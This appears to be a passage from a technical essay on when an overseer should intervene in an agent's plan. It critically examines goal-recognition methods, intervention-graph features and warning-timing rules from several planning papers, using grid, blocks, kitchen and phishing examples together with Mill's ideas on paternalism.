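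Information may not be enough to change the walker's route, because it changes what the walker believes about the route but not how much the walker minds the result. Suppose the overseer explains that a gardener wants people to keep off the bed, and the walker would now make up to w extra moves to spare the seedlings. At the start, four of the ten shortest routes avoid Y3, so any w above zero is enough. At X3, the detour takes two extra moves, so w has to be at least 2. If w is zero, the walker has no reason to change course at either square. With a real pit, w is presumably large, because the walker already wants to avoid falling in. Teammates are often in a similar position because they share a goal, so hearing about a new constraint usually gives them a reason to respect it.

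John Stuart Mill drew much the same line in *On Liberty* (1859) when he discussed the sale of poisons. He thought the law could require a label saying that a drug is dangerous, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" this. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would heavily burden people with legitimate uses. But a label won't stop a buyer who wants the poison for a murder, because he is counting on it to work. For that buyer, Mill proposed that the seller keep a register of the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. The register would make the crime harder to get away with, which gives the buyer a reason to stop even if he doesn't care about the victim.

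### Two standards for a correct intervention

One standard is what the agent would want if it knew what the overseer knows. Mill's example is a person about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. He says that anyone who sees this may seize the person and turn them back with no real infringement of liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river." The rescuer is serving a goal the person already has.

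The other standard is the overseer's wider goals. By this standard, an intervention is correct if it prevents u, whether or not the agent would agree.

If the walker doesn't know about the pit, both standards support stepping in. They differ when a walker knows about the pit and climbs in anyway to fetch dropped keys. Under Mill's standard the overseer should leave this walker alone, but under the other standard, and under the definition by Weerawardhana and colleagues, it should step in. None of the six parts of their problem covers what the agent knows about u, so telling the agent about the pit never changes whether the overseer should step in. The pit, the damaged road and the phishing link are persuasive examples because an informed agent would want the help, but the formal definition doesn't require this.

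Philosophers discuss this disagreement as paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) uses Mill's example of an unsafe bridge to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would hold the person back only to find out whether they know the bridge is unsafe, and would let them cross if they know and still want to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop them even then. The entry also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A weak paternalist would restrain somebody who jumps out of a window expecting to float to the ground, but not somebody who jumps because they think it's important to be spontaneous. Correcting an agent's beliefs about facts and effects is weak paternalism at most, and it is hardly paternalism if the overseer only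 offers information that the agent is free to ignore.

Mill's standard can be difficult to apply because someone has to decide what the informed agent would want. This is easy in the bridge case, where we add a single fact and the person's wishes stay the same. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, considers a much harder case. Mr. R. is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He is mentally competent, and the doctors have explained his condition. But two years earlier, he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever the state of his body. An intern argues that the doctors should refuse because Mr. R. is not himself. Ben-Moshe compares this with a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's stated wishes, because society thinks the patient's religious beliefs are mistaken.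 The intern judges Mr. R.'s request by values Mr. R. has held, whereas the doctor uses values from outside the patient.

Ben-Moshe argues that the intern's kind of interference is easier to justify. The comparison seems right, but applying Mill's standard to the intern stretches it a long way. Mr. R. isn't missing any facts, and the intern is guessing which of his two statements expresses what he really wants. Ben-Moshe accepts that nobody can know this for certain. An overseer that can override what an informed agent says by appealing to what the agent "really" wants could end up imposing its own goals and attributing them to the agent. It is safer to read the standard narrowly, so that the overseer adds the facts that bear on this plan and leaves the agent's goals as they are.

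The overseer has a stronger case for applying its wider goals when the plan would harm someone other than the agent. The gardener's interest in the seedlings doesn't depend on what the walker would want. Mill held that people answer to society only for conduct that harms others' interests, so the bridge argument was never meant to cover harm to others. He also didn't think that such harm always justifies interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination harms the other candidates, but nobody should step in to prevent that. An overseer that uses the second standard therefore has to justify its choice of u on grounds other than knowing more facts than the agent.

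### What was known and what happened

Mill's rescuer acts because someone has "ascertained" that the bridge is unsafe. Suppose the inspectors had mixed up two bridges and this one was sound. The person would have lost some time for nothing, but the rescuer would still have been right to act on their report. Now suppose that an officer turns people back out of spite, and the bridge happens to collapse an hour later. The result is good, but the officer had no justification for turning them back.

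Interventions are also hard to judge by their results, because a successful one keeps us from seeing what would have happened without it. Once the person has turned back, nobody finds out whether the bridge would have held. In a simulation we can rerun the walk without the intervention, but elsewhere we often have little to go on except what the overseer knew at the time.

The two judgements can differ even if the overseer is right about the whole floor. Suppose the walker is at X2 and about to go out of sight, so the overseer has to stop the walk now or not at all. Two of the three remaining shortest routes cross the pit. If the walker is equally likely to take any of them, stopping the walk turns out to be unnecessary one time in three, but it may still be the right decision each time. If falling in does harm h and being stopped does harm c, stopping is better on average when (2/3)h is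 greater than c.

Mill wouldn't let the overseer settle the matter with this sum. When there is only a danger and not a certainty, he says, a rescuer should warn people rather than hold them back, because only they can judge whether their reasons for crossing are worth the risk. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too absorbed to think. The overseer may know the 2/3 better than the walker does, but h and c are for the walker to judge. This argument covers only risks that people take on themselves, so it doesn't let a walker accept a risk on the gardener's behalf.

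An overseer's decision should be judged by what the overseer knew and what it could easily have found out. If Alice is heading for Address2 and there is time to ask her why, an overseer that redirects her without asking has made a poor decision, even if Address1 turns out to be right, because Eve might have moved the party that morning and told only her guests.

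## How can an overseer tell an unsafe plan from a safe one in time?

Even if an overseer knows exactly where the pit is, it has to work out from a few moves whether the agent will walk into it. One option is goal recognition, the part of plan recognition that identifies the agent's goal. The overseer could give a goal recogniser two candidates, d and u, and step in whenever it rates u as more likely. Weerawardhana and colleagues tested this and found that it often fails when safe and unsafe plans look alike. Their alternative is to search ahead for the places where the agent could still end up.

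### Recognising a goal by the cost of a detour

The main recogniser in their tests comes from the 2010 paper *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, in which Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent is more likely to follow an efficient plan to its goal than an inefficient one. If the moves seen so far would be a long detour on the way to some goal, the agent probably has a different goal.

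For each candidate goal G, a planning program finds the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and contains the observed actions O in the right order. It also finds the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without containing them. The cost difference is

Δ(G) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

and the probability of seeing these actions from an agent that wants G is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G)))

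which means: the more the observed actions cost an agent on its way to G, the less we should expect to see them. The constant β sets how strictly the agent keeps to cheap plans. If the difference is zero, the probability is 1/2. The last step is Bayes' rule, which multiplies P(O | G) by the prior, the probability that the agent wanted G before anyone saw it move, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

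An ordinary planner can find both costs. Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the planning model that becomes true only when all the observed actions have happened in order. The planner then solves the problem twice, once with that fact in the goal and once with its negation.

In their example, an agent crosses an 11 by 11 grid on which a diagonal step has length √2 and any other step has length 1. After six steps, the agent's route to goal A would have a total length of about 11.2, compared with 8.1 for another route, a difference of 3.2. For goal C the difference is 0.8. With equal priors and β set to 1, this makes C about seven and a half times as likely as A. The agent was actually heading for a third goal, E, which became clearly the most likely only around step 11.

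Early recognition was also hard in their experiments. In a game with 20 possible words to spell from blocks, a recogniser had six words tied for first place on average when given 10% of the actions, and still more than two when given half. It took about 20 to 35 minutes per problem because it had to find optimal plans. A version that used the first plan it found took under a minute, but with 10% of the actions, the right word was never among its top-ranked words.

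### Why it fails at the pit

This table covers the walk from W1 through X1, Y1 and Y2 into the pit at Y3. The middle columns give the cost differences that Weerawardhana and colleagues report. The last column comes from counting shortest routes and is explained below.

| Agent has reached | Δ for u (the pit) | Δ for d (the destination) | P(u) if every shortest route counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 45% |
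| Y1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 36% |
| Y2 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 45% |
| Y3 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 63% |

The differences are zero because each of these moves lies on a shortest route to the pit and on a shortest route to the destination. Each square can also be reached by an equally short route that starts differently, so the observed moves add no length to either route. With equal priors, the recogniser rates the two goals as equally likely at every step, and by the last step the agent is in the pit.

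Goal mirroring, another recogniser in the same comparison, divides the number of moves in the shortest plan for a goal by the number in the shortest plan that starts with the observed moves. On this walk, both ratios are 1 until the agent enters column Z. Either method can then tell the goals apart, because going back to the pit would take six moves in total instead of four. So an overseer can use them to confirm that the agent is safe after it has passed the pit, but not to warn it beforehand.

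In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) developed a measure of how long this kind of ambiguity can last. Their "worst case distinctiveness" is the largest number of moves an agent on an optimal path can make before its path fits only one goal. In their example, a passenger in an airport hall can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn towards one of two gates, so the value is 4. A single barrier cuts it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. The value for the grid is also 4, but there the four moves are the entire walk to the pit. That is the highest value possible for the grid, since the shared stretch can't be longer than the shortest path to the nearer goal.

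A barrier would help on the grid too, for a different reason. Suppose it closes the way from Y3 to Z3 and the walker knows about it. Then no shortest route to Z3 crosses the pit, and the four safe routes stay open, so a walker that keeps to shortest routes is safe without an overseer. But worst case distinctiveness falls only from 4 to 3, because a walker at Y2 could still be going to either square. An overseer that can change the floor should aim to remove the danger, which may do little to make the agent's goal easier to recognise.

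The ties arise partly because Ramírez and Geffner's method, as they point out, considers only an optimal plan for each goal and doesn't add up the probabilities of different plans. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one fits the observations, the method treats fitting and not fitting as equally likely, although not fitting should be three times as likely.

This floor is small enough for us to do the full sum, assuming the agent is equally likely to take any of the shortest routes to whichever square it wants. Six of the ten shortest routes to the destination start with the move to X1, as do three of the six shortest routes to the pit. With equal priors, the probability that the agent wants the pit is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 45%. The last column of the table continues this calculation for later steps. The calculation breaks the ties, but it favours the destination at every step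 until the agent is in the pit. In larger problems we can't do even this, because the sum runs over every successful way of carrying out a plan. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) calls such sums intractable to compute exactly and estimates them instead.

Goal recognition can also go wrong because Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent and the observer both have complete information about the starting state, but the walker doesn't know about the pit. An overseer that predicted the walker's route from its own knowledge would expect the walker to turn right at Y2 to avoid the pit, and would be most confident of this just before the walker fell in.

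### Why better priors don't help

When the cost differences are equal, the agent's moves carry no information about its goal, so each goal's probability stays at its prior. The overseer's decision on this walk therefore depends entirely on its priors.

Weerawardhana and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't intend to reach u, so the prior for u is about 0. Bayes' rule then keeps the probability of u at about 0 whatever the agent does, so the overseer never steps in. If the prior is instead weighted slightly towards the pit, the overseer flags every move that could still be part of a shortest route to the pit. This rule also interrupts every safe route.

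No intermediate prior fixes this, because the recogniser would still estimate whether the agent is aiming for the pit, while the overseer needs to know whether the agent will cross it. For a walker that picks evenly among the shortest routes to Z3, the probability of aiming for the pit is 0 and the probability of crossing it is 60%. In phishing, the prior for u is close to 1 for the attacker, but the victim completes the attack without having u as a goal.

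Goal recognition works better when the plans for d and u diverge early. In the game where the agent wants to spell CUP and the competitor wants to spell CUT, the cost differences after the second move are 2 for CUP and 4 for CUT, so CUP is the more likely goal. After the competitor puts T on P, the differences are 6 for CUP and 4 for CUT, so CUT becomes the more likely goal. This is the first move the overseer should flag. By the end, the difference is 16 for CUP and still 4 for CUT.

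An overseer could use goal recognition but replace the candidate goals with kinds of route, those that cross the pit and those that don't. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, describe a model that suits this purpose, although they use it to guide the search of planning programs, not to oversee anyone. The observer has a collection of possible plans, each weighted by how much the agent is thought to prefer it. To find the probability that an agent will reach a goal, the observer takes all the plans that begin with the observed moves and calculates the share of their total weight held by plans that reach it.

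If we replace "reach the goal" with "cross the pit" and give the ten shortest routes equal weight, the result is the share of remaining shortest routes that cross the pit. Rosa and colleagues also consider an agent that is equally likely to take any available action at each step. On the grid, this is the walker that tosses a coin wherever two shortest routes split. The model estimates the right quantity, but the overseer still has to guess the weights.

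### Searching ahead with an intervention graph

Weerawardhana and colleagues also study the agent's possible continuations. They first build what they call an intervention graph, which works like this:

1. Start from the present state.
2. Add every action that is possible there, including the competitor's if there is one, and the state that each action leads to.
3. Leave out actions that simply undo the previous one, and don't let anyone wait.
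4. Repeat this from each new state until the branches reach d or u.
5. When someone presents another action, move the starting point forward and update the graph.

A path through the graph to u is an unsafe suffix, and a path that reaches d without passing through u is a safe one. The overseer then computes five numerical features that describe how dangerous the situation is. In the worked example, a game, the agent wants to spell TAD and the competitor wants to spell BAD. The agent has just presented the action of picking up A. One of the graph's six paths leads to BAD, and the other five reach TAD safely.

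| Feature | How to compute it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | treat all possible actions as equally likely, multiply the probabilities along each unsafe path, and average over the unsafe paths | 0.08 / 1 = 0.08 |
| Desirability | do the same for the safe paths | (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 5 ≈ 0.07 |
| Distance to u | average number of actions before u on the unsafe paths | 3 / 1 = 3 |
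| Distance to d | average number of actions before d on the safe paths, rounded up | (3 + 3 + 7 + 7 + 3) / 5 = 4.6, so 5 |
| Active landmarks | share of the landmarks for u that are true now | 4 / 10 = 0.4 |

A landmark for u is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches u. In this game, "A is on D" is one, because nobody can spell BAD without it. Either distance is set to −1 if the graph has no path of the relevant kind. (The terms for desirability are rounded, which is why they seem to average only 0.064.)

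Weerawardhana and colleagues define risk as the probability of reaching u. Their formula gives this probability correctly in their example, which has a single unsafe path. With several unsafe paths, the probability of reaching u is the sum of the path probabilities, but their formula divides that sum by the number of paths. The next table shows the effect on the grid for the coin-tossing walker, counting only moves up or to the right.

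| Walker is at | Moves to the pit | Probability of falling in | Risk by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 4 | 69% | 0.11 |
| X1 | 3 | 50% | 0.17 |
| W2 | 3 | 88% | 0.29 |
| Y1 | 2 | 25% | 0.25 |
| X2 | 2 | 75% | 0.38 |
| Y2 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| X3 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

The formula gives a walker at Y2 a higher risk than one at X2 or W2, although the walker at Y2 is less likely to fall in. The risk also rises from W1 whichever way the walker goes. A real probability of harm can't rise after every possible move, because it has to equal the average of the chances after each move, weighted by how likely that move is. (Rosa and colleagues use the same property in a proof about their own model.) Here the formula mostly measures how close the walker is to the pit. This may not matter if a learning program only needs a useful number, but it affects how we should read the test results.

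### Sampling plans instead

An intervention graph can become too large to search, because every extra step multiplies the number of branches. Weerawardhana and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. A planner finds 50 unsafe plans, which lead to u, and 50 safe plans, which lead to d, all compatible with the agent's moves so far. They also build a reference plan for each outcome by joining those moves to the best continuation. They reason that if the agent's plan is unsafe, it should look more like the unsafe sample than the safe one.

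Separate measures compare how similar two plans are in the actions they contain, the states they pass through, and which actions make later ones possible. Edit distances count the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. The overseer also gets the smallest number of actions remaining before u and before d, and a score for how many landmarks the agent has already reached.

As Weerawardhana and colleagues describe the method, nothing makes the planner avoid u when it looks for plans to d. On the grid, the ten shortest plans to d include the six that cross the pit, so the sample meant to represent safe plans would start out mostly unsafe. This could be one reason the sampled features do worse in the tests, although they don't examine this possibility.

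### What the tests found

With either set of features, the last step is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to answer Yes or No. Weerawardhana and colleagues used four standard kinds: naive Bayes, decision trees, logistic regression and nearest neighbour. They trained them on 20 problems and tested them on 60 new ones, which differed in the number of blocks or the size and layout of the grid. Each test problem had ten action sequences, 600 in all.

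There were five sets of problems:

- **Blocks-1** and **Blocks-2** are spelling games with a competitor. The overseer has to flag the single move that completes the bad word in Blocks-1, and the whole sequence that leads up to it in Blocks-2.
- **EasyIPC** is a grid with locked squares, keys and traps.
- **Navigator** is a plain grid with traps, much like the walk to Z3.
- **Ferry** is about carrying cars between ports without using one that has been compromised.

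They scored each method with the F-score, which is

F = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

where TP is the number of correct interventions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect overseer scores 1. An overseer that catches half of the dangerous moves and raises one false alarm for each catch scores 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across classifiers and test sets, or across recognisers in the last column.

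| Problem set | Graph features | Sampled features | Goal recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-1 | 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Blocks-2 | 1 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| EasyIPC | 0.86 to 1 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| Ferry | 1 | 0.02 to 1 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
| Navigator | 0.72 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 | no score |

With graph features, 50 of the 60 scores are exactly 1. With sampled features, the scores depend heavily on the classifier. Nearest neighbour scored 1 on Blocks-1, where the other three scored 0.25, but it scored about 0.05 on EasyIPC, where naive Bayes and the decision tree scored 1. Someone picking a classifier before seeing these results could easily have picked a useless one.

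Goal recognition did well only on Blocks-2, where d and u are far apart. It has no score on Navigator because, according to the note under the results, the recognisers missed every dangerous move and raised no false alarms. In other words, they never answered Yes, which is what the ties on the grid would lead us to expect. (The main text of the paper mentions many false positives on Navigator, which doesn't fit with that note.)

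The overseer also has to decide before the agent's next move. On an Intel Core i7 computer, a decision with graph features took under 70 milliseconds in the two blocks games but up to 5.7 seconds on EasyIPC. On Ferry it took about a tenth of a second in one test set and around four seconds in the other two. Sampling took between about 0.3 and 1.8 seconds, so its longest delays were shorter than the graph's, but it was slower on the blocks games. Goal recognition usually took less than a quarter of a second. Any of these would be fast enough to help someone reading email, but a delay of several seconds per action would greatly slow a software agent.

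### How much the near-perfect scores show

In Blocks-1 and Ferry, as in the two grid problems, the correct answer is Yes only at the last step before harm. If the overseer builds its graph from the state that the presented move would produce, the distance to u is 0 exactly when that move brings about u, so this feature alone is enough to determine the answer. Most of the classifiers seem to have learned something like this. On Blocks-1 and EasyIPC, three of the four used only the distance to u. On Ferry and Navigator, all four used only risk, which also tends to rise sharply as u gets close.

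A much simpler overseer would get a perfect score on these four sets. It would apply the presented action to the current state and answer Yes if the result is u. Under the model's assumptions this rule can't fail, and it needs no graph or training. Weerawardhana and colleagues compare their classifiers only with goal recognisers, which were not designed to detect the last step before harm.

They also say they designed Blocks-1, EasyIPC, Ferry and Navigator around pairs of d and u that existing recognisers find hard to tell apart, and Blocks-2 to be easier for them. So the large gap in the scores confirms that goal recognition has a serious weakness, but we can't use it to estimate how often that weakness would matter in practice.

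Blocks-2 is the more interesting test because the overseer has to notice the danger several moves ahead. Most of the classifiers needed all five graph features for it, and they scored 1, but goal recognition scored between 0.90 and 1 on the same problems. So the new method has a large advantage where a trivial check would do, and at most a small one where the overseer needs foresight. The test doesn't include the combination that matters most, an early warning when d and u are close together.

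The labels and the features also come from the same planning model, so if the model omits a trap, the overseer will miss it and the score won't reflect the error. High scores show that a classifier can learn a rule from small problems and apply it to larger ones described in the same way, but not that the description is right or that a real agent would behave like the ones in the tests.

### Would a better recogniser help?

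Goal recognisers may be less reliable early on than older tests indicated. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the usual benchmarks reflect the biases of the planning programs that generated them. An agent can often reach the same goal by several plans, but these benchmarks don't test whether a recogniser can identify the goal from each of them.

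They therefore generated five plans for each goal and tested a well-known recogniser that scores goals by their landmarks. In their opening example, the recogniser was given half of the actions from each of five plans for the same stack of blocks, and it identified the right stack only once. They also measured the share of its selected goals that were correct. With 10% of the actions observed, this share was 81% when consistency wasn't required and 13% when the recogniser had to be right on all five plans. With every action observed, the shares were 95% and 93%. An overseer faces the same variety of plans because it can't choose which one the agent follows.

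Language models might do better because they contain a lot of information about how people behave. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four kinds of planning problem. The models received a description of the problem, a list of candidate goals and some of an agent's actions, with no examples to learn from. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those the model ranked as most likely.

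| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a model that anyone can download, looks best at the start partly because it named many goals. With 10% of the actions, it named about five of some 14 goals on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. Its precision, which gives less credit the more goals a model names, was 28%, against 39% for the landmark method. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence. Gusmão and colleagues found that its explanations often mentioned a relevant fact that its scores didn't reflect. However, their prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, and they leave open whether models would do better if they reasoned first.

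The figures for 10% may overstate how well an overseer would do. The actions in these tests are drawn at random from the whole plan, so a recogniser that sees a tenth of them may see one of the last moves. An overseer watching a plan unfold sees the first tenth, and by the time it has seen every action, it is too late to intervene.

Even perfect goal recognition wouldn't save the walker, because the overseer doesn't know the route. It may be able to learn the route by doing something other than watching. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) notes that earlier work on goal recognition implicitly assumes an observer that can't change its own position to recognise goals better. The overseer in the intervention problem is just as passive. If it could speak to the walker at Y2, it could ask which way the walker was going next, rather than the destination, and learn whether the plan was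 safe while there was still time to stop.

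## When should the overseer step in, and what should it tell the agent?

A question at Y2 works because the walker can still turn right. Elsewhere, a single move can make the goal unreachable, and an overseer that waits until it is sure of the agent's plan may speak up too late. *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetrys* (Caglar and Sreedharan, 2024) works out when an overseer should share what it knows and how much to share.

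### The kitchen with a one-way door

In their example, a wall divides a kitchen into a left and a right room, with an oven in each. A person starts in the left room and wants to switch on either oven. The only way into the right room is a one-way door. The overseer knows from its sensors that oil has spilled around the right oven since the person was last there.

By the coordinates in the paper, both ovens are six moves away, so the person's first moves could lead to either one. The overseer isn't confident that the plan will fail until after the fourth step, when the person has already gone through the door. A warning at that point still keeps the person from slipping, but they can't cook, because the oil blocks the way to the right oven and the door blocks the way back to the left one. A warning before they went through the door would have sent them to the left oven.

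The overseer could avoid this by telling everybody about the oil as soon as they come in. But people on their way to the left oven have no use for the warning, and Caglar and Sreedharan worry that these people would start to ignore the overseer. So the overseer needs a rule for deciding when waiting is worse than speaking. People don't seem to step in early by default. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), participants who could correct a robot often waited until the end of its task.

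### Tracking two versions of the world

The first step is to estimate how likely the agent's plan is to fail. Caglar and Sreedharan count a plan as failing if it reaches the goal in the agent's model but not in the overseer's, which makes it ill-formed by Shvo and colleagues' definition. The probability of failure is

P_F = Σ P(π | O), summed over all failing plans π

which means: take every plan that the agent wrongly believes in, and add up how likely the agent is to be following each one, given the actions O seen so far.

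There are usually far too many plans to list, so they build a single planning model that keeps track of both versions of the world:

1. Make two copies of every fact, one for what the agent believes and one for what the overseer believes. Add one more fact, "plan failed", which starts out false.
2. Allow an action whenever the agent thinks it is possible, and update the agent's copy as the agent expects.
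3. If the overseer also thinks the action is possible, and nothing has failed yet, update the overseer's copy too.
4. If the overseer thinks the action is impossible, make "plan failed" true.

In the kitchen, a plan to walk across the oil works in the agent's copy, but the step onto the oil is impossible in the overseer's copy, so "plan failed" becomes true there. A planner that searches this model for "oven on and plan failed" finds plans that the agent expects to work but the overseer knows will fail. If it searches for "oven on and not plan failed", it finds plans that work in both copies.

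The overseer can now give these two candidate goals to an ordinary goal recogniser. Caglar and Sreedharan use Ramírez and Geffner's method. The recogniser compares two ways of reaching the same goal, rather than testing whether the agent wants the oven or the oil, which was the wrong question at the pit.

However, the construction makes "plan failed" true only when an action is impossible, and a plan can also fail when all its actions are possible. Alice can walk to Address2 and still not be at Eve's party, so her plan fails by the paper's definition, but the model never marks it as failed. We could fix this by adding a last action, "finish", which is possible only if the goal is true in that party's copy of the facts.

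For the probabilities, Caglar and Sreedharan assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually prefer short plans:

P(π) ∝ e^(−length of π)

Each extra move makes a plan about 2.7 times less likely. On our grid, a route of seven moves is about 7.4 times less likely than one of five, but there are 113 routes of seven moves and only ten of five. The number of routes keeps growing faster than their weights shrink, so the weights don't add up to a finite total. The examples below therefore count only the shortest routes, which are all equally likely.

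Ramírez and Geffner's method avoids the sum by considering only the shortest plans, which brings back the ties between equally short routes. If nobody can step onto Y3 in the overseer's model, the recogniser's estimated probability of failure stays at 50% through X1, Y1 and Y2, so an overseer that warns only when failure is more likely than success would never warn this walker.

### The cost of waiting

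Caglar and Sreedharan describe the overseer's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case the agent's plan. At each step the overseer can stay silent or warn the agent by sharing its information. The overseer weighs the penalty for a warning, c_E, against the penalty for a failure, c_f, which should be much larger. Failure includes any state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, so walking through the one-way door counts even if the person never touches the oil.

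An exact solution would take too much computation, so they estimate the cost of staying silent for one more step:

Ĉ(wait) = P_F × Σ P(s′ | s) × C(s′)

Here s is the current state and s′ is a possible next state. C(s′) is c_f if s′ is a failure and c_E otherwise. The overseer assumes that a failing plan will either fail at the next step or require a warning then. It should warn now if this estimate is higher than c_E.

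The paper is unclear about whether the next-step probabilities cover all of the agent's plans or only the failing ones. In the text, they cover "each possible plan", but the formula has already multiplied by P_F, which makes sense only if the remaining terms concern failing plans. The table uses the second reading for the walk to Y2, with a warning cost of 1 and a fall cost of 10. Its last column gives the true average cost of waiting if the overseer makes the best choice at every later step.

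| Walker is at | P_F | Next step on a failing route | Estimated cost of waiting | Decision | True cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.60 | no fall | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 | wait | 0.90 |
| X1 | 0.50 | no fall | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | wait | 0.83 |
| Y1 | 0.33 | no fall | 0.33 × 1 = 0.33 | wait | 0.67 |
| Y2 | 0.50 | fall | 0.50 × 10 = 5 | warn | 5 |

The overseer waits at W1, although a fall is more likely than not, because it will have another chance to speak. At Y2 the probability of failure is lower, but the overseer will have no later chance. The rule also works here without an accurate P_F, since using the recogniser's 50% at every square gives the same decisions.

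With next-step probabilities over all plans, the estimate at Y2 would be 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.75, and the overseer would still warn. But if a fall cost only 3, this version of the formula would give exactly 1 and the overseer would stay silent, even though the true average cost of waiting at Y2 would be 1.5. The reading restricted to failing plans would give the correct 1.5.

An overseer that follows this rule from the start warns nine of every ten walkers. Of those nine, six were going to fall and three were going to turn right at Y2 anyway. Those three get a needless warning because this overseer sees only the moves the agent has already made. In the model by Weerawardhana and colleagues, the agent presents each move before making it, so the overseer could have waited to see which way the walker wanted to go.

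The rule also doesn't account for delay. A walker at X2 gets no warning because the next step can't be a fall, so the walker may go up to X3. The warning there comes in time to prevent a fall, but the walker has to go back down and loses two moves. We could fix this by adding a penalty for the detour to C(s′).

### Is the rule ever late?

Caglar and Sreedharan present a theorem that their estimate is never lower than the true cost of waiting. If this were right, the rule might warn earlier than the best possible policy, but never later.

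The table shows that the theorem doesn't hold as stated. At Y1 the formula estimates the cost of waiting at 0.33, but the true cost is 0.67, because two of the three shortest routes from Y1 go through Y2 and the overseer has to warn everyone who gets there. The formula counts only the one walker in three who would have fallen, which assumes the overseer will know by then whom to warn.

The proof makes the same assumption. It relies on a shortcut called QMDP, which treats all uncertainty as gone after the next step. This makes waiting look better than it is, because an overseer that is about to learn the agent's plan can save its warnings for agents that need them. In the proof, the shortcut is wrongly described as making waiting look worse.

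On the grid this does no harm, since both columns lead to the same decisions. It can matter elsewhere. Suppose that twenty equally likely walkers could be standing on some square. One of them will fall at the next step and six at the step after that, while thirteen are safe. The overseer can't tell the last nineteen apart in time. With the same costs as before:

- The formula gives 7/20 × (1/7 × 10 + 6/7 × 1) = 0.8. This is less than 1, so the overseer waits.
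- In reality, waiting costs 1/20 × 10 for the first fall, plus 19/20 × 1 for warning everyone else a step later. That makes 1.45, so the overseer should have warned at once.

A cautious rule with a guarantee would also count the penalty for warning the safe walkers. Let q be the probability that the next step is a failure, c_f the penalty for a failure, and c_E the penalty for a warning. The expected penalty for waiting is then at most q × c_f + (1 − q) × c_E, because the overseer can always warn everyone who hasn't failed at the next step. Since c_f is larger than c_E, this bound is higher than c_E whenever q is above zero, so the rule is to warn as soon as the agent's next move could be a failure. This rule makes the same decisions on our walk and warns the twenty walkers in time. But it would also warn a thousand people to save one from a stubbed toe, so an overseer that cares about needless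 warnings has to give up the guarantee or look further ahead.

### The smallest useful correction

Once the overseer decides to speak, it has to choose what to say, because it may know hundreds of things the agent doesn't, and most of them won't affect the plan. Caglar and Sreedharan give the example of the weather outside the house, which doesn't affect the choice of oven.

They define minimal intervention information as a set of corrections to the agent's model that meets three conditions. Every correction must come from a real difference between the two models. After the corrections, no failing plan may look valid to the agent. No smaller set may meet the first two conditions. A correction can add or remove a fact about the starting state, a part of the goal, or a precondition or effect of an action, so the definition covers both someone who doesn't know how file permissions work and someone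 who doesn't know about a spill. The first condition also stops the overseer from making up facts, such as a wall that would keep the walker away from Y2.

Two properties follow as the agent moves along:

- Corrections that are sufficient now will still be sufficient later, because the failing plans open to the agent later are continuations of ones that were open before.
- The smallest sufficient set never gets larger, and it may shrink.

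For example, suppose the grid has a second hidden pit at Z1. When the walker is at W1, the overseer has to mention both pits. If the walker goes up to W2, no shortest route leads to Z1 any more, so the overseer only has to mention the pit at Y3. After Z2, it doesn't have to mention either. The overseer can therefore prepare one message at the start, or wait and perhaps need only a shorter one. Waiting shortens the message only if the overseer ignores detours. Under the formal definition, the message must rule out every failing plan, however roundabout, and a walker at W2 could still go back to Z1. In the kitchen, the smallest message at every step is the full list of oily squares.

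The definition doesn't ensure that the agent has a good plan left. Suppose the person believes the left oven is broken, but somebody repaired it yesterday. Telling them about the oil removes every failing plan, so by the definition the overseer has said enough. The person now thinks neither oven will work and gives up. Caglar and Sreedharan assume in their timing rule that an agent who has received the corrections is sure to succeed, which isn't true here unless the overseer also mentions the repair.

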